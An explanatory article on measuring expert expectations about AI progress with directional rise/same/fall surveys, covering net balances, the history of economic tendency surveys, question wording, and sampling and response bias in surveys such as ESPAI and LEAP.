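# Measuring directional expert expectations about AI progress through surveys

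## What a directional survey is and where the method comes from

In a directional survey, people say whether something will rise, stay the same or fall, without saying by how much. The survey's organizers then combine the answers into one figure, most often the percentage who chose "rise" minus the percentage who chose "fall". Economists have polled companies this way since the first half of the twentieth century. Researchers can ask experts on artificial intelligence (AI) the same kind of question about what AI systems will be able to do, how dangerous they will be, or how much money will go into making them safe.

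### One question, four forms

For example, a surveyor has at least four ways to ask experts where spending is heading on AI safety research, meaning work to keep AI systems from causing harm. The table shows how two imaginary experts would reply, one who expects spending to grow by 20% a year and one who expects 2%.

| Answer wanted | Question | Expert who expects 20% a year | Expert who expects 2% a year |
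|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Will spending rise, stay the same or fall over the next 12 months? | Rise | Rise |
| Size | By what percentage will it change over the next 12 months? | 20% | 2% |
| Date | In how many years will it reach double today's level? | About 4 | About 35 |
| Probability | How likely is it to double within five years? | Perhaps 75% | Perhaps 1% |

The direction is the least informative of the four. These two experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten, yet they give the same answer, and the second could have said "stay the same" if 2% seemed too little to count. But almost anyone who follows the field can give a direction in seconds. A percentage takes much more work, because the expert has to decide what counts as safety research and find out what companies and governments spend on it now before thinking about next year. Experts who skip that work can still give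 a number that looks as precise as anyone else's.

Asking experts for a date works well for events, such as the first machine to pass some test. It works less well for a quantity that changes gradually, such as spending, because the answer depends on the threshold the surveyor chose, and an expert who thinks spending will never double has no year to give. Asking for a probability lets experts express doubt, and over many forecasts anyone can check whether the things they called 75% likely happened about three times in four. But respondents must be comfortable with probabilities, and the surveyor must define the event precisely enough that two people would later agree on whether it happened. A directional answer doesn't record how sure the expert is, so someone who is 51% sure of a rise and someone who is 99% sure both tick "rise".

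### Net balance and diffusion index

A directional question, then, is one that people answer with a direction of change and not with a number, date or probability. Suppose that 100 experts answer one, and that 55 say "rise", 30 "no change" and 15 "fall". Two summary figures are in common use:

- The net balance is the percentage answering "rise" minus the percentage answering "fall". Here it is 55 minus 15, or +40. It runs from -100, when everyone says "fall", to +100, when everyone says "rise".
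- The diffusion index is the percentage answering "rise" plus half the percentage answering "no change". Here it is 55 plus 15, or 70. It runs from 0 to 100, and at 50 the rises and falls cancel out.

The OECD's *Business Tendency Surveys* (2003), a handbook for statisticians, shows that the net balance and the diffusion index carry the same information on different scales. Readers need to know which one is reported, because a diffusion index of 70 is equivalent to the net balance of +40 in the example, while a net balance of +70 is much more lopsided, with at least 70 experts in 100 expecting a rise.

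Neither figure measures the size of the expected change. If all 100 experts expected spending to grow by 3%, and all of them reported that as a rise, the net balance would be +100.

The three percentages are combined into a single balance mainly to make charts easier to read. The OECD handbook plots American manufacturers' answers over several years, first as three lines for "up", "same" and "down" and then as a single line for the balance. The turning points are much easier to see in the single line. The handbook also warns that the percentages from one date have limited significance, and that such surveys become useful for analysis only as a series over time. A balance of +40 may only reflect the respondents' habitual optimism, but that habit would not so easily explain a drop from +60 to +40 among the same people.

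### How the method arose

Surveys collected answers without numbers long before anyone computed a balance from them. Sauer's *The ifo Business Survey* traces the idea to German harvest reports of the mid-nineteenth century, since a farmer can judge a crop's prospects without putting a number on them. The OECD dates business surveys of this kind, which economists call tendency surveys, to at least the 1920s. In the United States, an association of purchasing managers, who buy materials for manufacturers, began its own in 1931.

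In autumn 1949 the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, sent a questionnaire to a limited number of manufacturers across Germany and got 88 back. Much of the world later copied this model. Sauer and Wohlrabe's *Introduction to the ifo Surveys* explains that official statistics in post-war Germany had large gaps, and that many of the existing figures came out late and were then revised. Companies were also tired of questionnaires, and ticking a box is less trouble than looking up a figure. According to Sauer, the founders also thought ready-made categories would capture some things, such as a firm's view of its stocks or incoming orders, more accurately than numbers would.

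The ifo Institute added retailers to its surveys in 1950, wholesalers in 1951 and builders in 1956. It now receives around 9,000 replies a month. Its *ifo Business Surveys to Determine the ifo Business Climate Index* lists the three possible answers about business over the next six months: "more favorable", "unchanged" or "less favorable".

At first it was unclear whether firms' answers tracked actual production. In 1952, within three years of those 88 questionnaires, the statistician Oskar Anderson compared the survey's series with the official ones and found that they matched very well for many industries. The United Nations' *Handbook on Economic Tendency Surveys* (2015) also credits his work that year with the first regression method for such data, which uses past official figures to estimate how large a change each type of answer represents. The Dutch econometrician Henri Theil published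 a paper on the Munich survey the same year. He valued the survey because it showed how many individual firms were moving up or down, while published statistics gave only totals. The OECD lists his paper as pioneering work in another line of research, which treats each answer as reflecting a range of outcomes that the respondent considers more or less likely.

The American purchasing managers' survey became a monthly news item through the purchasing managers' index (PMI), which combines answers to several of its questions. According to Haver Analytics, an economic data company, more than 400 purchasing and supply executives from 18 industries now reply to the survey, and an index reading above 50 indicates expansion. The PMI is the best-known diffusion index, but it differs from a forecast because the managers mainly compare this month with last month.

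In Europe, the next step was to make surveys comparable across countries. According to the European Commission's *The Joint Harmonised EU Programme of Business and Consumer Surveys* (2023), the programme began with a decision on 15 November 1961 and first surveyed manufacturers in 1962. It added construction in 1966, consumers in 1972, retail in 1984 and services in 1996. National institutes do the fieldwork and may add questions and design their own samples, but they may not change the answer categories or the period a question covers, because balances from different countries would then measure different things. The programme now covers all 27 member states and five candidate countries. It samples about 134,000 firms and 32,000 consumers a month, though the number of firms that reply is usually about 30% lower.

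### Why economists wanted directions

The main attraction of directional surveys was speed. A manager can say that production will go up without checking the accounts, so firms return the form quickly and the institute can publish quickly. Under the European Commission timetable, institutes question firms in the first two or three weeks of a month and send in the results at least five working days before that month ends. According to the United Nations, other monthly statistics, such as those on production or employment, usually appear a few weeks after the month ends, and detailed annual business statistics appear about a year after the year ends.

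Managers form expectations, turn them into plans and then carry the plans out, but conventional statistics record only the last step. Tendency surveys also cover the first two, so they can detect a turn in the economy before the official statistics do. The OECD adds that people make fewer errors when they report a direction than when they report a level or an amount, which is plausible because they need to know less to report a direction.

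Another advantage makes the method look promising for AI. The question does not go out of date when the economy changes, because a firm judging its own situation can weigh whatever matters most to it at the time. Sauer gives the example of Russia and China, where the existing statistics no longer fitted once markets replaced central planning, and qualitative surveys proved an important supplement. Measures of AI progress have a similar problem. A test that separates strong systems from weak ones this year may be too easy for all of them next year, but experts can still say whether systems are better than they were a year ago.

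Two things do not carry over so easily. A factory manager reports on one factory. If 55% of firms expect to produce more and 15% expect to produce less, the balance of +40 describes how widely growth has spread among firms, which is what the word "diffusion" refers to. AI experts who answer a question about AI capabilities are all looking at the same thing. Among them, 55 against 15 is a disagreement about a single future, and at most one of the three answers can turn out to be right. A high balance then means that the experts agree, which is a different matter from broad growth, and different again from fast growth. (The ifo Institute has itself moved beyond firms: Sauer and Wohlrabe list a panel of economists that began in 2016 and an Economic Experts Survey that began in 2022.)

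The other difference is that no statistical office publishes an index of AI capability, so there is nothing like Anderson's official series to compare the answers with. Economists trust business balances because they have been able to compare them with production figures every month for decades.

### The surveys of AI experts

Five surveys give a fair picture of how researchers have questioned AI experts so far. The longest-running is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents its 2024 round and lists the earlier ones. The newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys a fixed group of people repeatedly, in rounds its organisers call waves. Two of the five are large studies from 2026. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the largest survey of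 AI researchers to date. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The fifth survey, by the polling organisation Pew Research Center, covers experts in the United States, and its results appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

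| Survey | Who runs it | Whom it covers | How many | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | AI Impacts | Researchers who have published at top AI venues | 352; 738; 2,778; 1,580 | 2016; 2022; 2023; 2024 |
| LEAP | Forecasting Research Institute | Computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy experts, with separate groups of skilled forecasters and the public | More than 300 experts | In waves since June 2025 |
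| Survey of AI researchers | O'Donovan and colleagues | AI researchers | More than 4,000 | Published March 2026 |
| Delphi study | Saeri and colleagues | AI experts from many countries | 272 | Three rounds, late 2025 |
| Pew expert survey | Pew Research Center | US-based authors and presenters at AI conferences | 1,013 | August to October 2024 |

Most questions in these surveys are not directional. ESPAI's respondents estimate when AI will match human abilities, how fast it will progress and whether the results will be good or bad for people. LEAP's panellists give numbers and probabilities, such as the share of American working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. In the Delphi study, experts spread their probabilities over five levels of harm for each of 24 risks, once assuming that organisations carry on as they are and once assuming that they take pragmatic precautions.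 The same experts also judged who should be responsible for dealing with each risk, which is a question about preferences rather than a forecast.

O'Donovan and colleagues write that most earlier surveys asked researchers to predict when AI would pass some technological threshold or how probable a catastrophe was. In their view, such questions hide the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science, so they asked about attitudes instead and included an open question about what worries researchers most. A directional question would only partly address their objection. Experts would not have to give a falsely precise year or percentage, but they would have no more room to explain their views.

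None of the five surveys has a net balance as its headline result, so readers have to compute it themselves, which only some questions allow. It can be computed for Pew's question about how AI will affect jobs over the next 20 years. According to Stanford HAI, 19% of the experts expected more jobs and 39% expected fewer, which gives a net balance of -20. The other 42% chose neither.

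## Wording the question so that "rise" and "fall" have one meaning

A net balance treats everyone who ticks "rise" as agreeing with everyone else who does. That only works if they all have the same change in mind, and "Will AI progress increase?" leaves them several to choose from. To rule out all but one, a surveyor has to settle eight things:

- the quantity
- the reference point, meaning what respondents compare it with
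- the horizon, meaning how far ahead they look
- whether they report what they expect or what they want
- any condition they should assume
- the number of answers on offer
- the no-change band, meaning the range of changes too small to count
- what someone without an opinion should tick

### Level, speed and acceleration

With AI, the usual trouble with the quantity is the word "progress". It can refer to how good systems are, how fast they are improving, or whether the improvement is speeding up. Suppose that an index of AI capability takes these values:

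| End of year | Level (index) | Speed (gain during the year) | Acceleration (change in the gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 140 | 40 | |
| 2 | 170 | 30 | -10 |
| 3 | 190 | 20 | -10 |
| 4 | 200 | 10 | -10 |

At the end of year 3, a surveyor asks whether AI progress will go up in the coming year. An expert who thinks of the level says "up" because the index will go from 190 to 200. An expert who thinks of the speed says "down" because a gain of 10 will follow a gain of 20. Someone thinking of acceleration could say "no change". All of them have forecast the series correctly. If 100 experts split evenly between "up" and "down" for these reasons, the net balance is 0 and the profession looks divided, although its members disagree only about what the question meant.

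Asking about the level removes the ambiguity but produces a nearly useless question. The best AI system a year from now is very unlikely to be worse than today's, since today's will probably still exist and its makers will still know how they built it. Almost everyone will therefore answer "rise" to "Will AI capabilities rise over the next 12 months?", and the balance will be near +100 whether the year brings small refinements or upheaval. A question about the level is more useful for factory output, which falls in every recession.

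"Will capabilities improve faster over the next 12 months than over the past 12?" is a much better question. Informed people can answer it either way, so the balance can rise or fall when their views change. It is also harder to answer, because respondents need a view of the past year as well as the next one.

Surveyors who ask whether progress will get faster also need to specify how to measure it. Suppose the longest task AI systems can manage grows from one hour to two, four and then eight in successive years. Progress is accelerating if measured by the hours gained each year (one, two, then four), but steady if measured by the growth factor, because the length doubles every year. Unless the question specifies which measure to use, experts who follow the field closely could give either answer.

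### Measurable versions of capability, risk and safety investment

Each of the three subjects can be measured in more than one way, and each measure can rise or fall for reasons other than a change in the subject.

| Subject | Measure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark index: a combined score on a fixed set of tests | Stops rising once systems get nearly everything right |
| Capabilities | Task time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time | Depends on the kind of task |
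| Risk | Probability of a defined harm in a defined period | Hard to check when the harm is rare |
| Risk | Number of incidents | Rises with wider use and better reporting |
| Risk | Expected harm: the size of each harm times its probability, added up | One huge, unlikely harm can outweigh all the others |
| Safety investment | Dollars | Rises when salaries and prices do |
| Safety investment | Staff | Leaves out computing power |
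| Safety investment | Share of AI spending | Falls when other spending grows faster |

The time horizon is already in use as a measure of capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) describes a LEAP survey wave in which panellists forecast results on the time-horizon benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

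Risk is the hardest of the three to pin down. If the number of users triples while incidents per user fall by half, the total number of incidents rises by 50% even though each user is safer. ESPAI's respondents rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved, such as AI spreading false information or helping dangerous groups make weapons. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that a scenario might cause concern because it is especially likely, especially disastrous or both, and that the answers don't reveal which. If concern about a scenario rose from one round to the next, nobody could tell whether researchers thought it had become more likely or more disastrous.

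ESPAI's questions about extinction drew a similar complaint. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, who took part and later regretted it, objects that the survey specified no mechanism for extinction and was unclear about what the AI could do or when. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that it is important to know whether most researchers are concerned about such risks. A broad question can measure that, but a question about whether risk is rising has to specify the harm, or respondents will each judge a different one.

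A directional question about a probability is better if it compares two periods, such as "Is an AI catastrophe more likely to happen in 2028 than in 2027?" Asking "Will your estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe be higher in a year?" is strange, because an expert who already expects to raise the estimate should raise it now.

Safety investment can rise in dollars while falling as a share of all AI spending. Suppose the world spends $50 billion on AI in one year, including $1 billion on safety research, and $200 billion the next, including $2 billion on safety. Safety spending has doubled, but its share has fallen from 2% to 1%. Someone planning how many safety researchers to train needs the dollar amount or the staff numbers, while someone worried that safety work is falling behind needs the share.

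Both figures depend on what counts as safety research. ESPAI's definition covers research aimed primarily at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities, and excludes any reduction in risk that capability research already achieves. This is good enough for asking about priorities, but anyone calculating the figures would still have to decide how to count a project that makes a system both safer and more useful.

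### Reference point, horizon, preference and condition

Respondents can compare the future with a fixed period, such as 2026, or with a moving one, such as "now" or "the past 12 months". A moving reference point keeps the question usable in every round, but the same answer refers to a different starting level each time, which makes balances harder to compare. For a quantity that builds up over a year, such as spending, "higher than now" is also unclear, whereas "higher in 2027 than in 2026" compares two annual totals.

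The horizon can also be fixed or moving. "By the end of 2030" gives respondents four years in one round and three in the next, so their answers may change just because the deadline is closer. "Over the next 12 months" always gives them a year. If the horizon is long, an expert who expects a surge followed by a slump can't report both.

Respondents may also pay too little attention to the time horizon. In the 2023 ESPAI, one group estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something comparably bad, with no time limit, and another group estimated the chance of this within 100 years. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 5% in both groups, and means of 16.2% without the time limit and 14.4% with it. The respondents may have believed that most of the danger lies in the next 100 years,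 or they may have skimmed past the time limit.

One verb often determines whether a question calls for a forecast or a preference. The same person can give opposite answers to "Will governments spend more on AI safety?" and "Should governments spend more on AI safety?" People who think governments neglect AI safety are especially likely to answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second.

Surveyors add a condition when they want to exclude a possibility. ESPAI's main question about dates asks when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A question about the speed of progress could include "if no new regulation takes effect". Without that condition, some experts will allow for new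 laws and others won't. But adding it means that the answers no longer describe what the experts think will happen, and anyone who quotes the result has to quote the condition too.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for forecasts with and without the assumption that AI progress would be rapid. Without that assumption, the median respondent in every group expected the share of American adults in the labour force to decline slightly, in line with an ageing population. Assuming rapid progress, experts expected it to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 and attributed about half of that drop to AI. Both forecasts would count as "fall" in a directional survey. To find out what effect experts expect AI to have, a surveyor would have to ask whether participation will be lower with rapid progress than without it.

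Some experts reject the condition itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read ESPAI's questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that some of them required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build HLMI, which not every AI researcher accepts. Surveys could get around this by also asking respondents how likely each pace of progress is, as Karger and colleagues did. People who doubted the premise could then say so and still answer the rest.

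### How many answers, and what counts as no change

Three answer options are enough to calculate a net balance. ESPAI generally offers five when it uses a scale of this kind, for instance from "much slower" through "current speed" to "much faster". Five options are safer because an analyst can later merge "somewhat faster" with "much faster" but cannot split "faster". However, "somewhat" and "much" then need definitions too, or experts will use them to mean different amounts.

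"No change" causes more problems than "rise" or "fall" because respondents decide for themselves how small a change counts as none, unless the surveyor specifies it. The surveyor can do this by adding "count anything within 5% as no change" to the question. The best width for this band depends on how much the quantity usually changes. If it usually grows by half each year, almost nobody would choose "no change" with a 5% band, while a 50% band would hide most of the differences the surveyor wants to find.

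"Don't know" has to be a separate option from "no change", because otherwise people with no opinion tend to choose the middle. Suppose 40 experts say "rise", 20 say "no change", 20 say "fall" and 20 have no opinion. If those last 20 tick "no change" because no option fits better, the net balance is +20. If the surveyor excludes them and calculates percentages from the remaining 80, it is +25. Either treatment is defensible if the surveyor reports it.

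Few ESPAI respondents chose an opt-out answer where one was offered. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues excluded 29 answers of "other" from the question about the preferred pace of progress, and between 2 and 22 answers of "I don't understand" for each of the 11 scenarios. A directional survey about safety budgets might well get more opt-outs, since researchers can publish on AI without knowing what anyone spends on safety.

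### Three ESPAI questions that look directional

The answers to three ESPAI questions are not forecasts of direction, though a hurried reader could mistake them for forecasts because they run from less to more or from slower to faster.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked respondents which rate of global progress over the next five years "would make you feel most optimistic for humanity's future", assuming that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Much of this wording is good because it names a speed and not a level, gives a horizon and states a reference point, "current speed". But the question measures a preference, or strictly speaking a feeling, not an expectation, so an expert who is certain that progress will accelerate and dreads it would answer "much slower".

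Another question is how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", with answers from "much less" to "much more". The word "should" makes it clear that the question is about preferences, but a headline such as "Experts see more AI safety research" would leave unclear whether experts want more research or expect it. "Prioritise" also doesn't correspond to any of the measures of investment, since society could give safety a higher priority through funding, laws or the choices of individual researchers. The baseline changes too, because "currently" refers to the time of the survey. A researcher whose ideal budget never changes would answer "much more" before a large increase in funding and "about the same" after it.

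The third question is about the past. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked whether machine learning had progressed faster in the first or the second half of the respondent's career. Later rounds asked the same about the area of AI in which the respondent had worked longest. The question correctly asks people to compare speeds, and they can answer from experience. But the periods they compare depend on how long they have worked in the area. The median respondent in 2023 had spent five years there, and so compared roughly the last two and a half years with the two and a half before. A colleague with 20 years' experience compared the last ten years with the ten before. Most respondents chose the second half, which suggests that progress had sped up over many different periods, but a slowdown in the most recent year might not show in the answers.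 To turn this into a forecast, a surveyor would have to give everyone the same two periods, one of them in the future.

### How much the wording changes the answers

ESPAI is also the best source of evidence on wording, because its organisers randomly assign different versions of a question to different respondents. The largest gap is between forecasts for two events that look nearly the same. Some respondents estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI). Others estimated when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people ("full automation of labour"). Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close, but in 2023 the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

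Grace and colleagues write in the preprint that they don't know why, but they mention several possibilities:

- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- People who answered the other question had first estimated dates for four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and had named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their final date back.
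- Although both definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", some people may have taken full automation to mean that employers would actually have replaced the workers.
- Some may have included physical work when they thought of occupations but not when they thought of tasks.

A subtler difference in wording also changes the forecasts. In ESPAI, half of the respondents named the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave its probability within fixed numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 40. In 2023, answers to the first form implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and answers to the second implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, who first reported this effect in ESPAI, call the two forms logically equivalent except that they sample different points on the same probability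 curve. They have no evidence that either form is more accurate, so they average the results.

Probabilities of disaster can also be inconsistent. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a median of 5% for human extinction caused by AI in general and 10% for extinction caused by people failing to control AI. The second outcome is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely. AI Impacts suggested that the discrepancy might be due to chance, since different people answered each question and the typical answer lay near the divide between 5% and 10%. But the 2023 survey had far more respondents and the same medians. Its means were closer together, at 16.2% and 19.4%, though still in the wrong order.

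The most extreme case comes from outside ESPAI. In 2023 Karger and another group of colleagues asked college graduates to estimate existential risks from AI in different ways, and the answers differed by a factor of almost a million. People gave much lower estimates when they first saw the odds of some rare events. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers' training in numbers might protect them from such a large effect.

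Some changes of wording have no detectable effect. In 2023, half of the respondents to the question about prioritising safety research saw an extra example of such research, reducing bias in AI models. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of the other half.

Most of these experiments concern dates and probabilities, so they don't measure how much a change of wording would shift a net balance. The direction of change may depend less on wording. The forecast dates for HLMI and for full automation were decades apart, but both moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Both forms of the HLMI question also gave a shorter wait in 2023 than the combined forecast had in 2022. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the date for full automation moved more than 25 years later. Small samples may explain that, because only about 100 people answered the question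 on full automation in 2016 and about 200 in 2022.

One practice is to keep a question's wording unchanged once the series has begun. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that another team ran a follow-up in 2019 but reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so much of its data is not directly comparable. Another practice is to test the wording before the first round. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes test respondents explaining aloud what they think each question means as they take the survey. For a directional survey, half a dozen such conversations would probably be enough to expose a confusion between level and speed.

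### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

In November 2025, LEAP's organisers misreported the answers to one of their questions. They had written three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the "moderate" one, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days. In the "rapid" one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

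The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the first version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics objected that the question asked for a share of votes, not a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expert should then expect an average share of 30% (a quarter of 90% plus three quarters of 10%), although the most likely share is 10%. If the expert misreads the question as asking for the probability of rapid progress, they will write 25%. At least one panellist later admitted misreading it, and nobody knows how many others did.

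By early December the institute had corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the original design, arguing that they can score a forecast of the panel's vote in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. That is an advantage, but most readers want to know what the experts themselves expect, and asking them directly is better for that. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios again in a study published in March 2026, but asked respondents for their own probability of each. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%.

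The labels were also disputed. One critic thought that even the slow scenario described far more progress than was likely by 2030, leaving people who expected less with no suitable option. A co-author of the report replied that the wording "best match" covered such people, and added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. So "slow" meant either a large advance or no further progress, depending on the panellist. The institute had described each scenario in detail but had not tied the word "slow" to any past speed. A directional question with the answers "slower than in 2026", "about the same" and "faster than in 2026" would avoid that problem if everyone measured speed the same way.

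### Three vague questions, rewritten

The questions in the right-hand column of this table share these instructions: "Report what you expect, not what you would like. Allow for any new laws or other events that you think likely. If you have no view, tick 'don't know'."

| Vague question | Rewritten question |
|---|---|
| Will AI capabilities increase? | Will the task time horizon of the best publicly available AI system grow by a larger factor during 2027 than it did during 2026, by about the same factor (within 10%), or by a smaller one? |
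| Is AI becoming more dangerous? | Will the number of incidents in which an AI system's error or misuse kills someone, as counted by [a named database], be higher in 2027 than in 2026, about the same (within 10%), or lower? |
| Will AI safety get more support? | Will safety research make up a larger share of the AI research spending of [five named companies] in 2027 than in 2026, about the same share (within a tenth of a percentage point), or a smaller one? |

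The surveyor should print the definitions of "time horizon" and "safety research" beside the questions, along with the latest figures for 2026, so that respondents don't have to guess the starting point. The number of incidents could rise just because there are more users, so a surveyor who cares about the danger to each user should ask about incidents per million users. The spending question depends on companies publishing comparable figures. If they won't, the number of safety researchers they employ may be easier to get, though it measures something slightly different.

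## Choosing the experts and keeping rounds comparable

Even a clear question gets different answers from different groups. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Both figures can be accurate because they describe different populations.

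People who survey firms can usually start from a business register, but no register lists AI experts. The organisers of each AI expert survey therefore have to draw up their own list of people to choose from, called a sampling frame.

### Four ways of finding experts

| Survey | How the organisers find people | Whose opinion the result represents |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | Write to every author at six AI venues whose address they can find | Researchers who recently published there and chose to answer |
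| LEAP | Recruit a fixed panel from several professions | The panel's members, in the proportions recruited |
| Delphi study | Use a database, referrals, an open form and professional networks | People who work on AI risk, after reading one another's reasons |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | Let researchers opt in | The 103 researchers who took part |

ESPAI's sampling frame is the easiest to check. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at five conferences and in one journal, and found email addresses for 92% of them. Anyone could rebuild that list without having to judge who counts as an expert. But it includes doctoral students with one paper and leaves out company scientists who publish nothing. Grace and colleagues also note that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical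 forces that affect AI. This matters more for some directional questions than for others. Machine-learning researchers can compare this year's progress with last year's, but the people who set safety budgets are better placed to say whether those budgets will rise or fall.

LEAP's mix of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts suits questions that go beyond the technology. However, a single balance for the whole panel depends on how many people the organisers recruited from each group, and there is no correct ratio of economists to computer scientists. Separate balances for each profession would be more informative.

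Saeri and colleagues, researchers at MIT and elsewhere, required participants in their Delphi study to have at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. They invited 826 people from their database and from participants' referrals, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other experts came through an open form and professional networks, for which there is no response rate. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. Participants also rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. In a directional survey that worked this way, the balances for two risks might differ only because different people rated them.

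The distinguishing feature of a Delphi study is the feedback between rounds, which here included histograms of everyone's ratings and the written reasons. This feedback can clear up misunderstandings, such as confusing the level of AI capability with its speed of improvement, but it also means the final answers are no longer independent of one another. If a balance went from +20 in September to +40 in November, the experts might have reacted to events or persuaded each other. The team also pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saves time but makes it easy to leave them unchanged. To measure a trend, a surveyor should compare first-round answers from one year with those from the next.

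An opt-in survey such as Cybernews's has no record of who saw the invitation and ignored it, so nobody can tell how those people differ from the ones who answered. The Cybernews balance describes 103 people, and applying it to the whole field is guesswork. Small samples are more useful for collecting arguments. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. The organisers asked early participants to suggest others, including people who might disagree with them, which makes it less likely that referrals stay within one social circle.

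News reports often leave these differences out. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) opens with a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A reader needs to know how the organisers found the researchers before treating such a figure as the view of the profession.

### How many people answer

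In 2023, AI Impacts sent invitations to 20,066 addresses, and 1,607 of them failed to arrive. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%, compared with 17% in 2022. For the 2024 round, the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, or about 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 for the analysis.

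Part of the drop from 15% to 10% may come from a difference in counting. The 2024 rate seems to include addresses that didn't work. Calculated the same way, the 2023 rate would be 14%, which would still mean a fall of about a quarter in one round.

These rates are not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, which would lead one to expect about 10% for invitation lists as long as theirs. AI Impacts puts the rate for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey at 4%, and also holds it against that survey that its authors apparently excluded 20% of completed questionnaires. (AI Impacts' own 2024 round went on to drop 23% of its replies, though for a stated reason.)

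A low response rate only distorts the result if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Take the example of 55% "rise", 30% "no change" and 15% "fall", and suppose that people who expect a rise are more likely to reply than everyone else:

| How likely "rise" people are to reply, compared with others | Balance the survey shows | Balance among everyone invited |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | +40 | +40 |
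| 1.5 times as likely | +40 | +27 |
| Twice as likely | +40 | +17 |
| Three times as likely | +40 | +5 |

This table doesn't include the response rate. A survey with a 60% response rate could be as unrepresentative as one with a 10% rate, although the largest possible error shrinks as more people respond.

### The argument over who stays silent

Readers disputed how large such a difference could be in the comments under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post on the 2023 results. A commenter called lilly, who has run surveys, thought that researchers who aren't worried about AI might never have opened the questionnaire. She said some medical journals want response rates above 60%, and suspected that respondents were younger, less well paid and more often academics than nonrespondents. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked for numbers. If worried researchers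 were three times as likely to answer, the share who gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance would fall from 40% to about 20%. He found a factor of three implausibly large because the biggest gaps between demographic groups were about 1.5. A factor of 1.5 would put the true share nearer 30%.

AI Impacts tried to limit self-selection by researchers worried about AI. According to its FAQ, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and extinction first came up on the third page. AI Impacts also compared respondents with non-respondents. Women were 66% as likely to take part as the average person invited, and people with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. The Asian-educated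 group expected human-level AI sooner and put the risk higher, so their lower participation would have shifted the results towards later dates and lower risk.

Senior researchers were also harder to recruit. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part. AI Impacts concludes that seniority makes little difference to views on extremely bad outcomes. The citation data support this, since 59% of the highly cited respondents gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. But among respondents with 20 or more years in their field, the figure was 48%.

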